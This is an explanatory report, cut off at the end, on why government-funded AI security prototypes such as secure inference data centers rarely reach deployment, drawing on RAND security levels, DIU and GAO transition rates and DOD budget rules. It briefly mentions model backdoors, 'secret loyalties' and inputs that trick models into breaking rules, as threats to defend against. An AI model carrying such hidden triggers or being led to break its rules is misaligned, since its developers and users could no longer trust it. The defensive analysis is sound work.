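# Why government security prototypes for AI often fail to reach deployment

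## What is a government security prototype for AI, and when does it count as deployed?

A government security prototype for AI is a working version of a protective technology that a public agency pays for so it can be tested before anyone commits to buying it or running it at scale. It might be a chip that keeps an AI model encrypted while it runs, a tool for finding flaws in the surrounding software, or an entire guarded building. Governments have bought prototypes for decades, mostly of weapons, sensors and military software, and many that passed their tests never went into use. People who study defense procurement call the gap between a successful prototype and funded production or use the "valley of death".

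Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a prototype of the largest kind, in which the US Department of Defense (DOD, also called the Department of War) or the Department of Energy (DOE) would pay for small, highly protected data centers. These would handle inference (running a finished AI model to answer requests) but not pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of making a model. Engineers would use them to test security technologies and solve design problems, and staff would learn how to run such a facility.

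Suppose DOE builds a prototype, and the best attackers it can hire spend months trying to break in and fail. Someone must then decide whether to build more and keep them running. Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and he expects them to need several federal departments, the intelligence agencies, chip makers, cloud providers and AI companies. The office that paid for the prototype cannot arrange all of this on its own.

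### From prototype to deployment

Government technology programs would call the pilot data center a prototype. If DOE paid for it, perhaps alongside competing designs, and showed the results to agencies and companies that might want one, the whole effort would be a demonstration program. Transition happens when a technology's developers hand it over to an organization that pays for it and uses it. Deployment is a stricter standard that requires routine use in real operations, an owner, and continuing funding.

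Official records use these words more loosely. In *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined six projects of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a DOD office that buys prototypes from commercial companies. None of the six was a secure AI data center, and GAO did not choose them as a representative sample, but they show how far a finished test can be from routine use. Two small undersea vehicles for the Navy completed their prototype stage in 2019. One reached a Navy production contract in 2023, and the other was still waiting for one. GAO also listed an aircraft design as having "transitioned" although the contract the Air Force had signed was for further prototyping.

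By contrast, a third project, Harmonious Rook, had prototypes in use but no production contract mentioned in its GAO entry. It used commercial data to detect deliberate interference with satellite navigation, and by November 2024 three of its four prototypes were supplying data to operations in several organizations. Nothing in the entry shows who would pay for them the following year. Nevo's pilots could end up in the same position, since he would have them host sensitive work for government clients while engineers were still testing the design. Even with clients using it, such a pilot would close when its funding ended unless someone had taken it over.

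DOD's standard scale for the maturity of a technology is the technology readiness level (TRL), which runs from 1 to 9. At TRL 1 scientists have observed a basic principle, at TRL 2 someone has thought of an application, and at TRL 3 experiments on separate pieces support the idea. At TRL 4 the components work together in a laboratory, and at TRL 5 they work together in a reasonably realistic simulated environment. Prototypes in the usual sense are at TRL 6, where a representative model works in a relevant environment such as a high-fidelity laboratory, and TRL 7, where a version close to the planned system works in an operational environment such as an aircraft. A technology reaches TRL 8 when its final form passes its tests, and TRL 9 when it has worked in real missions.

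Nevo wants government-funded research on secure AI hardware to reach at least technology readiness level (TRL) 5, and preferably higher. A pilot data center that ran mock requests would be around TRL 6, and one that served real users would be around TRL 7. The scale describes only the technology, so a system can reach TRL 9 after a few successful missions and still have no budget line, no office in charge of it and no one requesting another.

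### Three meanings of "AI security"

People use the phrase "AI security" for three kinds of work, and a government might pay for prototypes in any of them.

The main concern here is protecting AI systems from theft and tampering. Theft can involve the model itself or the research behind it. Tampering includes sabotage and hidden changes to a model's behavior. *AI Integrity* (2026) covers such hidden changes, including backdoors (concealed triggers that switch on behavior the owner never intended) and "secret loyalties". Data centers matter to both problems because they hold so much of value in one place. For that reason, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats those used to train the most advanced models as a distinct class of infrastructure, with capable states and sophisticated insiders among the likely attackers. A draft from the National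 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards, compares the threats to such sites with their existing protections (*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, 2026).

Making models resist deceptive inputs is a different problem from protecting them against theft. Without ever touching the data center, an attacker may feed the model text or images that trick it into breaking its rules, or plant misleading material in its training data. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from a nonprofit task force of security specialists, call detecting such material an open research problem and judge the best available defenses insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A prototype that better secures the data center would not solve this problem. The two problems partly overlap, because an input that makes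 a model run an attacker's code can be one step in stealing the model.

The phrase can also mean using AI to secure other software, for instance by having a model search programs for flaws. Nevo cites figures showing that the share of companies with AI-powered systems for managing cybersecurity rose from 17 percent in May 2023 to 55 percent in August 2024. He adds that a compromised AI system in that role would make software less safe. These tools are easier to pass on than a secure data center, so success with them is weak evidence about whether anyone would adopt such a facility.

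### Model weights and the five security levels

The model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are usually what a thief most wants from an AI company. Anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why the theft would be so profitable. Estimates put the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at $78 million, and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. Running a stolen copy would cost a fraction of a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the thief could remove every restriction the developer had placed on its use. However, the weights fill terabytes of storage, so copying them out is easier to notice than stealing a document.

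RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to gain access to the weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each. The table includes only a few of the measures RAND lists, and each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

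| Level | Attackers it should hold off | Some measures RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An insider threat program, interfaces that hinder copying, two independent layers of security |
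| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Critical protections built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The main difference between SL4 and SL5 is how much priority a state gives to getting the model. RAND estimated that each of the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop. SL5 concerns the handful they prioritize. Thiergart and colleagues roughly estimate that such an attack would involve the equivalent of 1,000 people, with skills years ahead of what is publicly known, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

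No demonstration can fully reproduce such an attack, so successful tests show less about a security prototype than about an undersea vehicle. RAND's experts disagreed most at the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND cautiously defined SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of those operations.

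In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was not yet possible and would probably take help from the national security community. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a secure inference data center (SIDC), a purpose-built SL5 facility for running finished models, which RAND thinks builders could make today with proven technologies. RAND has also extended the five levels from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are harder to guard because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

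### The organizations involved

Five organizations come up repeatedly in this subject, four of them parts of the US government. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which DOD set up in 1958, pays companies and universities for research that the armed services would consider too risky or too long-term. It generally hands successful results over to others instead of operating them itself. Nevo proposes that DARPA develop ways to rewrite insecure software, and that it extend formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, to the most advanced AI systems.

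The Department of Defense created the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) in 2015 to bring commercial technology into the military. DIU uses other transaction agreements, which are flexible and exempt from most procurement rules. A company can answer a DIU notice with five pages or 15 slides, and DIU expects a prototype to take 12 to 24 months. It awarded 450 prototype agreements from fiscal year 2016 through 2023, and about half of the completed prototype projects led to a production award.

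Much of the measured evidence on what happens to defense prototypes comes from reviews by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit and investigative arm of Congress. GAO can recommend changes to an agency but cannot order them.

RAND, a nonprofit research organization that works largely on public policy and defense, has studied how defense technology gets adopted and also proposed the SIDC. It is confident that the SIDC is ready to build, but it is judging its own design.

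The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced its change of name and purpose. President Trump has campaigned to have AI called "SI", for "Super Intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*), and the center is now officially CAISSI, though NIST's website still uses both abbreviations. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties as writing security guidelines, making voluntary agreements with AI developers, and testing models for dangers such as hacking ability, but not building or running a secure facility. Nevo gives CAISI a part in the feasibility study for an SL5 data center and leaves the construction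 to DOD or DOE.

### What a prototype needs after its tests

After testing, the pilot data center still needs money, an owner, permission to run, and a user who benefits from it before it can be deployed.

Funding has to continue after the demonstration budget ends. DIU officials told GAO that even when a prototype works, the program office may struggle to secure long-term funding. Sometimes the DOD partner arranges this funding early. One DIU project was a set of software and hardware tools that gave troops information from public sources. The partner had included money for the next stage in its future budgets before DIU took on the project, and a production agreement followed.

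The owner is an organization that is responsible for the system day to day, including hiring the guards, replacing failed chips and patching the software. Program managers call the office or company they expect to take on this role the transition partner. In defense, the most settled form of ownership is a program of record, which has its own line in the multi-year budget and an office responsible for it. Nevo suggests that the government own the full-scale facilities and run them through public-private partnerships, as DOE does with its national laboratories.

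Before a federal agency may use a computer system, an official must accept the risk of running it and sign an authorization to operate. This decision is separate from any test result. A private company doesn't need this authorization for its own systems, but someone still has to declare a building fit for the models inside it. RAND offered its security levels as guidance rather than a compliance regime, so it didn't specify who should do this. Thiergart and colleagues assign the job to the company's chief security officer or site security manager.

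For a prototype to be deployed, its benefits to the user have to outweigh the drawbacks, and the user is often not the office that paid for it. When DIU took on a project to gather commercial data on hacking threats, U.S. Cyber Command wanted the data for its own work and was prepared to pay for both the prototype and follow-on work. By September 2024, three of the four prototypes had led to Cyber Command production awards. An AI company that moved its models into a building like the SIDC would get protection from foreign intelligence services but would have to accept few outside connections, fixed software and tight limits on who could enter.

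## How often do government prototypes reach deployment?

Nobody appears to have counted how many government prototypes reach deployment. Most published figures measure transition, which is a looser standard. For US defense technology, they range from about 14 to 86 percent, depending on the projects included and the definition of success. None of these figures covers AI security prototypes as a group, so this section has to rely on figures for defense technology in general.

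### Programs that report success

The most favorable figures come from GAO's *Defense Technology Development* (2013), a review of 20 DOD programs for moving technology from researchers to military users. The programs committed about $7.9 billion in fiscal years 2010 through 2012 and reported that, on average, more than 70 percent of their projects had transitioned. Rates ranged from 56 percent for an Army program that rushes equipment to troops to 86 percent for the Navy's Future Naval Capabilities program, which spends three to five years preparing a technology for the offices that buy the Navy's weapons and equipment.

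The programs reported these rates themselves, over different periods and with different definitions of a transition, so the rates don't show that the valley of death is a minor problem for government prototypes in general. For example, the Army, Navy and Air Force each ran a program to make weapons cheaper to manufacture. The Army reported a rate of 79 percent, the Air Force 70 to 80 percent and the Navy 57 percent. The Navy counted a project only when a manufacturer had put the result to use, and fewer projects get that far than are handed over to a program office.

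Some of the largest programs had no transition rate. DOD's grants and contracts for small-business research accounted for more than a third of the $7.9 billion, but GAO could not get complete transition data for them because DOD did not require all of the businesses to report it.

The programs GAO reviewed reported 545 transitions over the three years. Of these, 348 went to acquisition programs (the offices that buy weapons and equipment) and 76 went straight to troops. The other 121, nearly a quarter, went to places such as test centers, research organizations and industry for further development. SwampWorks, a Navy program for high-risk ideas, sent 43 of its 56 transitions to such recipients and reported a 75 percent success rate. Its staff thought it enough to show that an idea was feasible, so that others in the Navy could develop it further. That is a sensible goal for a research program,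 but technology passed to another developer has not yet reached users.

A technology that reached an acquisition program could still fail to deploy. Most of the programs that funded these technologies could not tell whether this had happened, because they stopped tracking a project around the time they stopped paying for it. In the Navy, however, a review board traced 155 products that Future Naval Capabilities had delivered to acquisition programs between fiscal years 2006 and 2011. Of these, 21 percent had reached the fleet, 35 percent were still with the acquisition programs, and 44 percent had failed to deploy.

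The program's reported transition rate was 86 percent, but its deployment rate was 21 percent. The deployment rate could still rise, since weapons take years to build, but it could not pass 56 percent even if every pending product succeeded. If the pending products succeeded at the same rate as those with known outcomes, about a third of the 155 products would reach the fleet. The 155 products also exclude any project that failed before the handover. These figures are the best direct evidence that defense prototypes often fail to reach deployment, although they come from a single Navy program more than a decade ago.

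GAO's *Defense Technology Development* recommended that DOD make all its transition programs follow their projects this way. DOD declined because it thought tracking hundreds of projects would take too much time and labor. Five years later, GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's rate

The Defense Innovation Unit's (DIU) transition rate depends heavily on the denominator. According to its *FY 2023 Annual Report*, DIU awarded 450 prototype agreements between fiscal years 2016 and 2023, and 62 of them led to follow-on contracts. That is about 14 percent, but DIU gave its transition rate as 51 percent. GAO explains that DIU's figure is based on projects with at least one completed prototype agreement, not on all the agreements it awarded.

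Neither number is the true rate. The 14 percent is too low partly because it counts unfinished work as failure, and DIU awarded 90 of the 450 agreements in fiscal 2023 alone. A rough correction is to count only the 279 agreements DIU awarded by the end of fiscal 2021, which had at least two years to finish, the longest DIU expects a prototype to take. Dividing the 62 transitions by 279 gives 22 percent. This is still imprecise, because some of the 62 may have come from newer agreements, and some of the older agreements may yet lead to production, as the one for the Navy's undersea vehicle did after a four-year wait.

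The other difficulty is that one project can hold several agreements, so the success rate depends on which is counted. GAO examined six DIU projects with 22 agreements among them, nine of which belonged to a single project on communications in space. By late 2024, five of the 22 agreements (23 percent) had led to production awards. Those five came from three of the six projects, so half of the projects had succeeded. Six projects are too few to generalize from.

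Which rate is fairer depends on why DIU signed more than one agreement for a project. If the Navy needs one undersea vehicle and pays two companies to build competing prototypes, one design is expected to lose, and counting it as a failure is too harsh. If four companies each build something for a different customer, as some did in DIU's project on satellite navigation interference, each prototype needs its own buyer, and counting the whole project as a success after a single sale would overstate the result. A rate for projects with a completed prototype also leaves out any project that failed before finishing one.

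By September 2022, 52 prototypes had transitioned, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Annual Report FY 2022* (2023).

| What the 52 transitions are compared with | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All prototype agreements awarded | 360 | 14 percent |
| All projects started | 157 | 33 percent |
| Projects with at least one completed prototype | Not given | 47 percent (DIU's own rate) |
| Projects in which all prototyping had ended | 57 | 91 percent |

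The 91 percent is not a success rate, because one project can produce several transitions and some transitions come from projects that are still running. The 33 percent has the same flaw and also includes projects that had barely begun.

DIU's own rate has risen every year, from 41 percent at the end of fiscal 2021 to 47, 51 and then 56 percent. The 56 percent figure comes from *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (Beck 2024), prepared testimony for a House subcommittee by DIU's director at the time. (The cover is dated 2024, but the text cites a memorandum of March 2025.) Beck reported 81 new agreements and 13 transitions in fiscal 2024, which brought the totals to 531 agreements and 75 transitions. Transitions are still 14 percent of all agreements, a share that has hardly changed since fiscal 2022. The official rate is cumulative, so it can rise when a project that finished its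 tests years ago wins a contract, even if newer projects do no better.

The yearly counts are much less steady. Transitions fell from 17 in fiscal 2022 to 10 in fiscal 2023, while the cumulative rate rose. In Defense News' *Pentagon technology hub sees lower transition rate, higher value deals* (2024), DIU said the number depends on how long prototyping takes, how it turns out, and whether a government partner is ready and has funds.

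The 56 percent appears to be the latest public figure. In May 2026, Beck's successor gave Congress no new count or rate in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (West, 2026), but he said that putting technology into the hands of troops was "the only measure of transition that matters". That measure is closer to deployment than a signed contract is, but using it would require DIU to publish how often troops receive the technology.

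The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) currently counts a transition when a prototype is completed successfully and results in a production or service contract with a government body. It also counts a listing in the General Services Administration's catalog, from which federal agencies can order. A listing does not commit anyone to buy, though it can lead to sales. Saildrone, which makes uncrewed boats for surveillance at sea, sold $7.4 million worth in the four months after its listing. A place in a program of record is a firmer sign of use, and *DIU FY22 Transitions* (2023) reported that only 16 of the 52 solutions had one. Some of the other 36 may well be in regular use, since an agency can pay for a service from its operating budget, but the count does not establish this.

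One encouraging sign for security technology in DIU's figures is that its cyber portfolio produced 16 of the 52 transitions from only 59 agreements. That rate of 27 percent is about twice the rate for DIU as a whole. AI and machine learning came next at 22 percent, while autonomous vehicles and related systems reached 10 percent and energy had no transitions. But the cyber successes that DIU describes were mostly software and data services. DIU said that one threat-data service Cyber Command adopted would be easy to extend to other teams because the software was light and needed little training or engineering, which is not true of a secure data center.

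### Contract ceilings

Officials often describe transitions by contract value, which overstates adoption. DIU put its 62 transitions at $5.5 billion, and in one place its annual report calls this the total value of contracts awarded. The figure is a ceiling, the most that agencies may spend under those contracts, and they can order far less.

The Army's augmented-reality headset would count as a success in a tally of production awards, but it shows how large the gap between an award and deployment can be. Microsoft won a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion to supply soldiers with a modified version of its commercial headset. Hardware and software problems delayed the program, and the Army then scaled it back. By April 2025 the Army had committed about $1.4 billion, roughly 6 percent of the original ceiling, and was planning a new competition to design and prototype another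 version.

A few large contracts can also dominate the total. DIU's combined ceiling rose by about $0.6 billion in fiscal 2023, when it had ten transitions, and the undersea vehicle contract alone was worth up to $350 million.

The money committed under an agreement is better evidence of deployment than the agreement's spending ceiling, but neither proves that a system was deployed. In 2018, DOD awarded a prototype agreement for a computer system to support background investigations across the government. The responsible agency planned to fully deploy the system in 2019 but missed that date. It signed a production agreement in 2021 and had committed $324 million by April 2025.

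### Production contracts that DOD does not track

DIU accounts for a small part of DOD's prototyping. Its new prototype agreements in fiscal 2024 were worth about $400 million. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that DOD as a whole committed more than $16 billion that year to prototypes through other transaction agreements (OTAs), the kind DIU uses. DOD committed about $2 billion to production through OTAs.

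The second sum is about 12 percent of the first, but this ratio is not a reliable estimate of the share of prototypes that are adopted. The production money in 2024 went to prototypes from earlier years, and a few expensive systems can account for much of either total. The more serious problem is that DOD can also buy the finished product without an OTA, using a standard contract under the ordinary procurement rules, and it has no reliable system for linking those contracts to the prototypes that led to them.

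Each year, for a report to Congress, DOD staff try to match prototype OTAs by hand to later production awards. For fiscal 2023 they listed 48 standard production contracts that followed prototype OTAs. GAO checked the list and found that only seven were standard production contracts. Most of the others were OTAs. DOD had accidentally left a field out of the form it sent to contracting staff and has since restored it.

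The missing contracts matter because they seem to be the usual route for large systems. GAO reviewed 18 Army and Space Force weapon efforts that had used prototype OTAs and found that ten planned to move to standard contracts for production. At least two of the ten had reached production by March 2025. One was a ground-based air defense system whose prototype agreements date from 2018 and 2019. The Army fielded the first vehicles by 2021 and equipped a battalion in fiscal 2024.

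GAO recommended that DOD track the standard contracts it awards under a legal authority that lets it skip a new competition after a successful prototype, and DOD agreed. However, the ten efforts planned not to use that authority, so the recommended tracking could still miss the most common path in GAO's sample.

DOD can also deploy a system without a production contract. Two of the 18 efforts were satellite programs that planned to buy everything through prototype OTAs, replacing each batch of satellites after about five years. They expected to field more than 100 satellites by 2026. A count of production contracts would treat them as prototypes that never transitioned, so the true deployment rate could be higher or lower than DOD's incomplete records indicate.

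*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Van Epps, 2026), a proposal in Congress, would have DOD report every year how many successful prototype projects had moved into procurement, production or programs of record and how many had not, with separate figures for AI and for cyber. It counts a project as successful if it met the requirements of the military department or agency that sponsored it. The report would therefore separate prototypes that worked but found no buyer from prototypes that did not work. The term "valley of death" applies only to the first group, which none of the rates above isolates.

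### When an unused prototype is still a success

A low adoption rate is not always a bad sign, because the purpose of a prototype may be to learn something. *The Nature and Role of Prototyping in Weapon System Development* (Drezner, 1992), a RAND study that reviewed the literature on 287 systems and surveyed the managers of 41 US weapon programs, defines a prototype as hardware or software that people can test in a realistic setting. A prototype's most important feature, according to the study, is that it produces information for judging risks and making better decisions about what to buy. By that standard, a prototype that leads the government to decide against buying a system has succeeded.

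One of the 18 weapon efforts GAO examined was a self-propelled howitzer with a longer range, which the Army began developing in 2019. The Army planned to put a new turret and gun tube on an existing vehicle, but tests showed that the new parts could not withstand repeated firing. It stopped testing in December 2022, canceled the effort in 2023, and began to consider buying similar howitzers that industry already made. The Army lost what it had spent on development but avoided buying a gun that would wear out.

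A prototype that is never deployed can still be justified if its test result could have changed a decision someone had to make. This includes the losing design in a competition, since the buyer needed something to compare with the winner. It doesn't include a prototype that met its requirements but went unused because nobody had budgeted for the next stage, since the test result made no difference. Nor does it include a demonstration of something that everyone involved already knew was possible.

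Drezner's data give some reason for caution even about the favorable cases. If prototypes lead to better decisions, programs that use them should stay closer to their planned costs and schedules, but he found few significant differences between programs with and without prototypes in cost growth, total duration or delay. The information may still have been useful. Managers may have built prototypes mostly for their riskiest programs, which would hide a benefit, and Drezner wrote that he could not separate the effect of prototyping from other influences on a program. But an agency that defends an unused prototype as a source of information should be able to name the decision it informed.

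The same standard could apply to a pilot secure data center. If hired attackers got in through its cooling controls and the engineers changed the design of the next building as a result, the pilot would have been worth paying for even if it never served a user. If the attackers failed, the result would be valuable to an agency or AI company deciding whether to build such a facility, provided the government shared the findings with it. If no one were facing that decision, the result would lose value each year as chips and attack methods changed.

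## Why does the money run out after a successful demonstration?

A prototype that passes its tests often runs out of money because the funds that paid for it can legally pay only for research. Buying more copies and keeping them running requires other kinds of funds, which the military services divide up about two years before they can spend them. The evidence comes from US defense technology in general, since nobody appears to have published a budget history for an AI security prototype. This explanation applies only where the government would be the user, because an AI company that copied a government-funded design would pay for it from its own budget, on its own schedule.

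### Different money for research, buying and upkeep

Congress funds DOD through appropriations, which are laws that state what each sum is for. Most of the money falls into five categories, which officials call "colors of money". A secure data center might need money from all five.

| Category | What it pays for | Time limit for committing it | Possible use in a secure data center |
|---|---|---|---|
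| Research, development, test and evaluation | Designing, building and testing prototypes | 2 years | The pilot and the attacks on it |
| Procurement | Finished equipment | 3 years (5 for ships) | Servers for later sites |
| Operation and maintenance | Day-to-day running, repairs, civilian staff | 1 year | Power, guards, software patches |
| Military construction | Buildings | 5 years | The buildings for later sites |
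| Military personnel | Pay for service members | 1 year | Any uniformed staff |

An official who spends money outside its category breaks federal law. If a pilot finishes its tests $5 million under budget, the manager could spend the money on more tests, but not on servers for a second site or on guards once the facility is in routine use. The "full funding" policy in the Department of Defense's *Financial Management Regulation Volume 2A, Chapter 1* (2008) also generally requires a year's procurement budget to cover the whole cost of the items ordered that year. An office therefore cannot start buying a large system with whatever it has left over.

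DOD has plenty of money to build prototypes. It requested more than $40 billion for advanced component development and prototyping in fiscal 2026, according to GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026).

The division between budget categories caused a funding problem for the Army's Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN), a ground station that combines data from satellites and other sensors. *Case Studies of Technology Transition* (Hyatt, Kojac and colleagues, 2024), a George Mason University study for a commission on reforming DOD's budget process, reports that the Army had planned about $299 million of procurement money for TITAN in fiscal 2024, hoping to produce stations sooner. Its acquisition leaders then concluded that procurement money could not pay for prototypes. That left the program with too little research money for its prototyping phase and a large sum it could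 not use.

The Army persuaded Congress to move TITAN's funds before the 2024 budget became law, and staff called the change quick and painless. The two companies competing for the work were less satisfied. One said the Army had split the expected prototyping money between them, and the choice of a winner slipped by 18 to 20 months. TITAN was a high-priority program with support in Congress, so an ordinary prototype would probably have more trouble.

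Money in one budget category is also of little use without matching money in another. Congress once gave the Space Development Agency, which launches a new batch of military satellites about every two years, extra money to field some of them a year early. It did not fund the launches, which are paid for with procurement money and must be ordered about two years ahead. By the time the agency had the satellite money, DOD had already closed its next budget. Congress eventually added money for the launches too. A government data center could get stuck the same way, with money for servers but none for the building or the guards.

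DOD can move money between budget lines, which is called reprogramming, but moving more than $10 million requires the agreement of four congressional committees. Congress also cuts some lines on the condition that no money be moved into them. A Navy official described how this affects small orders. Congress cuts an order from four vessels to three and removes $10 million, the price of one. The builder then charges more per vessel, so the three cost $33 million instead of $30 million, and the Navy cannot move the missing $3 million into the line.

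### The two-year wait

DOD plans and spends its budget through a four-stage cycle called planning, programming, budgeting and execution. In planning, senior officials list the capabilities the department needs. In programming, each service spreads the money it expects over a five-year plan of projects. In budgeting, each service turns the first year of that plan into a detailed request, which goes to Congress with the president's budget. In execution, the department spends what Congress approves.

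Suppose a prototype security system for AI servers passes its last test in September 2027, and a service wants to buy it. The services have just drafted their plans for fiscal 2029, which starts in October 2028, so the prototype has to wait for fiscal 2030. Fiscal years start on October 1 and take the name of the year in which they end. The dates below follow the sequence that TITAN's staff described to Hyatt and colleagues.

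| Date | Step toward fiscal 2030 money |
|---|---|
| Early winter 2027 | The program office finishes its request |
| Spring 2028 | The service's headquarters weighs it against other programs |
| Autumn 2028 | The Office of the Secretary of Defense reviews the service's plan |
| February 2029 | The president sends the budget to Congress |
| October 1, 2029 | Fiscal 2030 begins, the earliest date for planned money |
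| December 2029 | Congress passes the budget, if it is late |
| March 2030 | The program office can sign contracts |

The money could arrive 25 months after the successful test at the earliest, though 30 months is more realistic. TITAN's staff also put the gap at 30 months, counting from when a budget is drafted to when the money is spent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the budget cycle for any fiscal year typically begins more than two years before the spending does, which for fiscal 2030 means before October 2027. GAO counts from when a project is proposed and puts the wait at almost two years. A program office that finished its request in early December 2027 would wait about 22 months, until October 2029.

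A prototype that succeeds in January may wait longer for money than one that succeeds in September. If it passed its tests in January 2028, just after the program office had finished its budget request, it might not receive funding until October 2030, 33 months later, unless someone senior added it to the request late.

The wait is a bigger problem for technology that ages quickly, such as AI hardware. By 2030, the servers in this example would be at least two years older than when they passed their tests, and the office might need to test their replacements before buying them. One member of TITAN's staff said that "planning is a waste of time since the tech is changing so much".

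Late budgets add to the wait. When Congress has not passed a budget by October 1, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which continues funding at about the previous year's level and generally forbids new programs, including prototypes due to enter the budget for the first time. In March 2025 Congress funded DOD without a full-year budget, and a military official told Robertson and Albon (2025), in *Uncertainty is the only constant in the Pentagon's budget outlook*, that it was "going to be kind of a disaster". Navy staff told Hyatt and colleagues that new funds typically reach a program two months after a continuing resolution ends, which leaves about half a year to spend them. Congress may then cut the program for spending too slowly.

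Congress can shorten the wait by adding money that DOD did not request. In 2019 it gave the Navy $42 million to buy a prototype uncrewed ship at least four years earlier than the Navy had planned. The Navy bought the ship without settled requirements or money in its long-term budget for more. Staff called the ship an "orphan child" because only another addition by Congress could have paid for the next one.

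Reformers have known about the wait for years. Harris (2023), in *Capitol Hill commission urges overhaul of Pentagon budget planning*, reported that the budget commission's interim report had 13 recommendations for immediate action and 10 possible larger changes. The Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to DOD, went further in *Scaling Nontraditional Defense Innovation*, urging DOD to take a large share of research funding out of the cycle. Yet in February 2026 GAO still described the same four stages and the same wait of almost two years, so October 2029 remains a sensible estimate for the example.

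One obstacle to reform is that Congress benefits from the slow budget process. GAO notes that the process gives Congress the information it needs for oversight, but an Air Force official told Hyatt and colleagues that it had become a tool for Congress to keep control of the services. Lawmakers still want that control. In the summer of 2026, they backed some of the administration's fiscal 2027 spending plans but resisted how DOD wanted to spend the money, according to McDougall (2026), in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 defense budget*.

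### What helped new programs and what displaced them

Hyatt and colleagues looked at six cases. Four were programs: TITAN, the Navy's uncrewed ships, the Army's robotic vehicles, and the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which fly uncrewed alongside fighters. The other two were the Space Development Agency and the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, a small office that finds quick solutions to urgent requests from commanders in the field.

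Support from a senior official made the clearest difference. The uncrewed aircraft were the top priority of Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, and a member of the program thought it was the only one to get its full funding. Kendall also rescued FOO Fighter, a DARPA project that had met its research goals. The Department of the Air Force had left it out of two annual budget plans, and other possible partners disliked the technical risk. After Kendall learned of the project and made it one of his priorities, the Space Development Agency took it over. Other prototypes may not be able to count on similar help, since the rescue depended on a busy official hearing about the project.

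Broad budget lines also helped. The Army kept all its robotic vehicle work in one line, so when experiments favored a single common chassis over separate light and medium designs, the program could change course without asking Congress to move money. The Navy's ships had three separate lines, and a cut to one could disrupt work that depended on the others. However, TITAN's staff found narrow lines easier to defend, having seen the Army treat one very large line as a source of cash for other needs.

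New work also did better when it continued something Congress already funded. TITAN began in 2020 inside an older Army intelligence program. Congress accepted it as a continuation, so the Army did not have to win approval for a new program. One staff member thought TITAN would barely have been starting in 2024 if it had taken the normal route. By this logic, a secure data center for DOD would stand a better chance as an upgrade to a classified computing program than as a new budget line. Frequent contact with Congress made such arrangements easier. The Air Force program briefed congressional staff every quarter, and the Space Development Agency gave them detailed comparisons of estimated and actual costs.

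The two clearest cases of displacement come from the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell. One was a hardware system worth about $25.7 million, which the cell helped develop and troops used through fiscal 2021. The service responsible for it had expected to keep it in the field until 2025, but stopped paying once the system lost its official status as an urgent need, because upkeep would have meant buying fewer of an unrelated system. The other was a $28 million software tool that merged data from several sources. For two years no budget plan included it, and users protested at the prospect of losing it. The general responsible for the funding was eventually told to cut another program, and a DOD agency took over the tool.

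Neither sum is large for a department that requested nearly $180 billion for research and development alone in fiscal 2026, but each dollar had to come from a program that already had defenders. Jeff Kojac, one of the researchers, says in *New Research Shows How Technology Adoption Programs Can Succeed*, an article from the defense communications association AFCEA, that a new program that neglects Congress will be "a casualty". During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, a separate war fund often paid for urgent equipment, so the services did not have to cut anything. That fund is gone, so new equipment probably takes money from existing programs more often. But money was not the whole problem even then, because the office had to press repeatedly for a $6 million request from 2006.

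These cases help show how displacement happens, but not how often. The evidence comes mostly from interviews with people who worked on the programs, and all four programs still had funding, so there is no comparison with programs that lost it. Two of the three officials interviewed about the Army's robotic vehicles also said that the budget cycle had little effect and that test results had driven the important decisions.

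Hyatt and colleagues also point out that the valley of death can be a useful filter, since many technologies do not deserve production money. The service that dropped the $25.7 million system may have chosen correctly. Nobody measured whether the system was worth more to troops than the equipment the service bought instead. Without that comparison, an unfunded prototype is not proof of a bad budget process.

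### The research office can set priorities but not budgets

GAO found that DOD's Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering has little power to change the budgets that the Army, Navy and Air Force write for themselves. This limits its ability to protect promising prototypes, even though it oversees DARPA, writes the department's science and technology strategy and names the technologies DOD considers critical.

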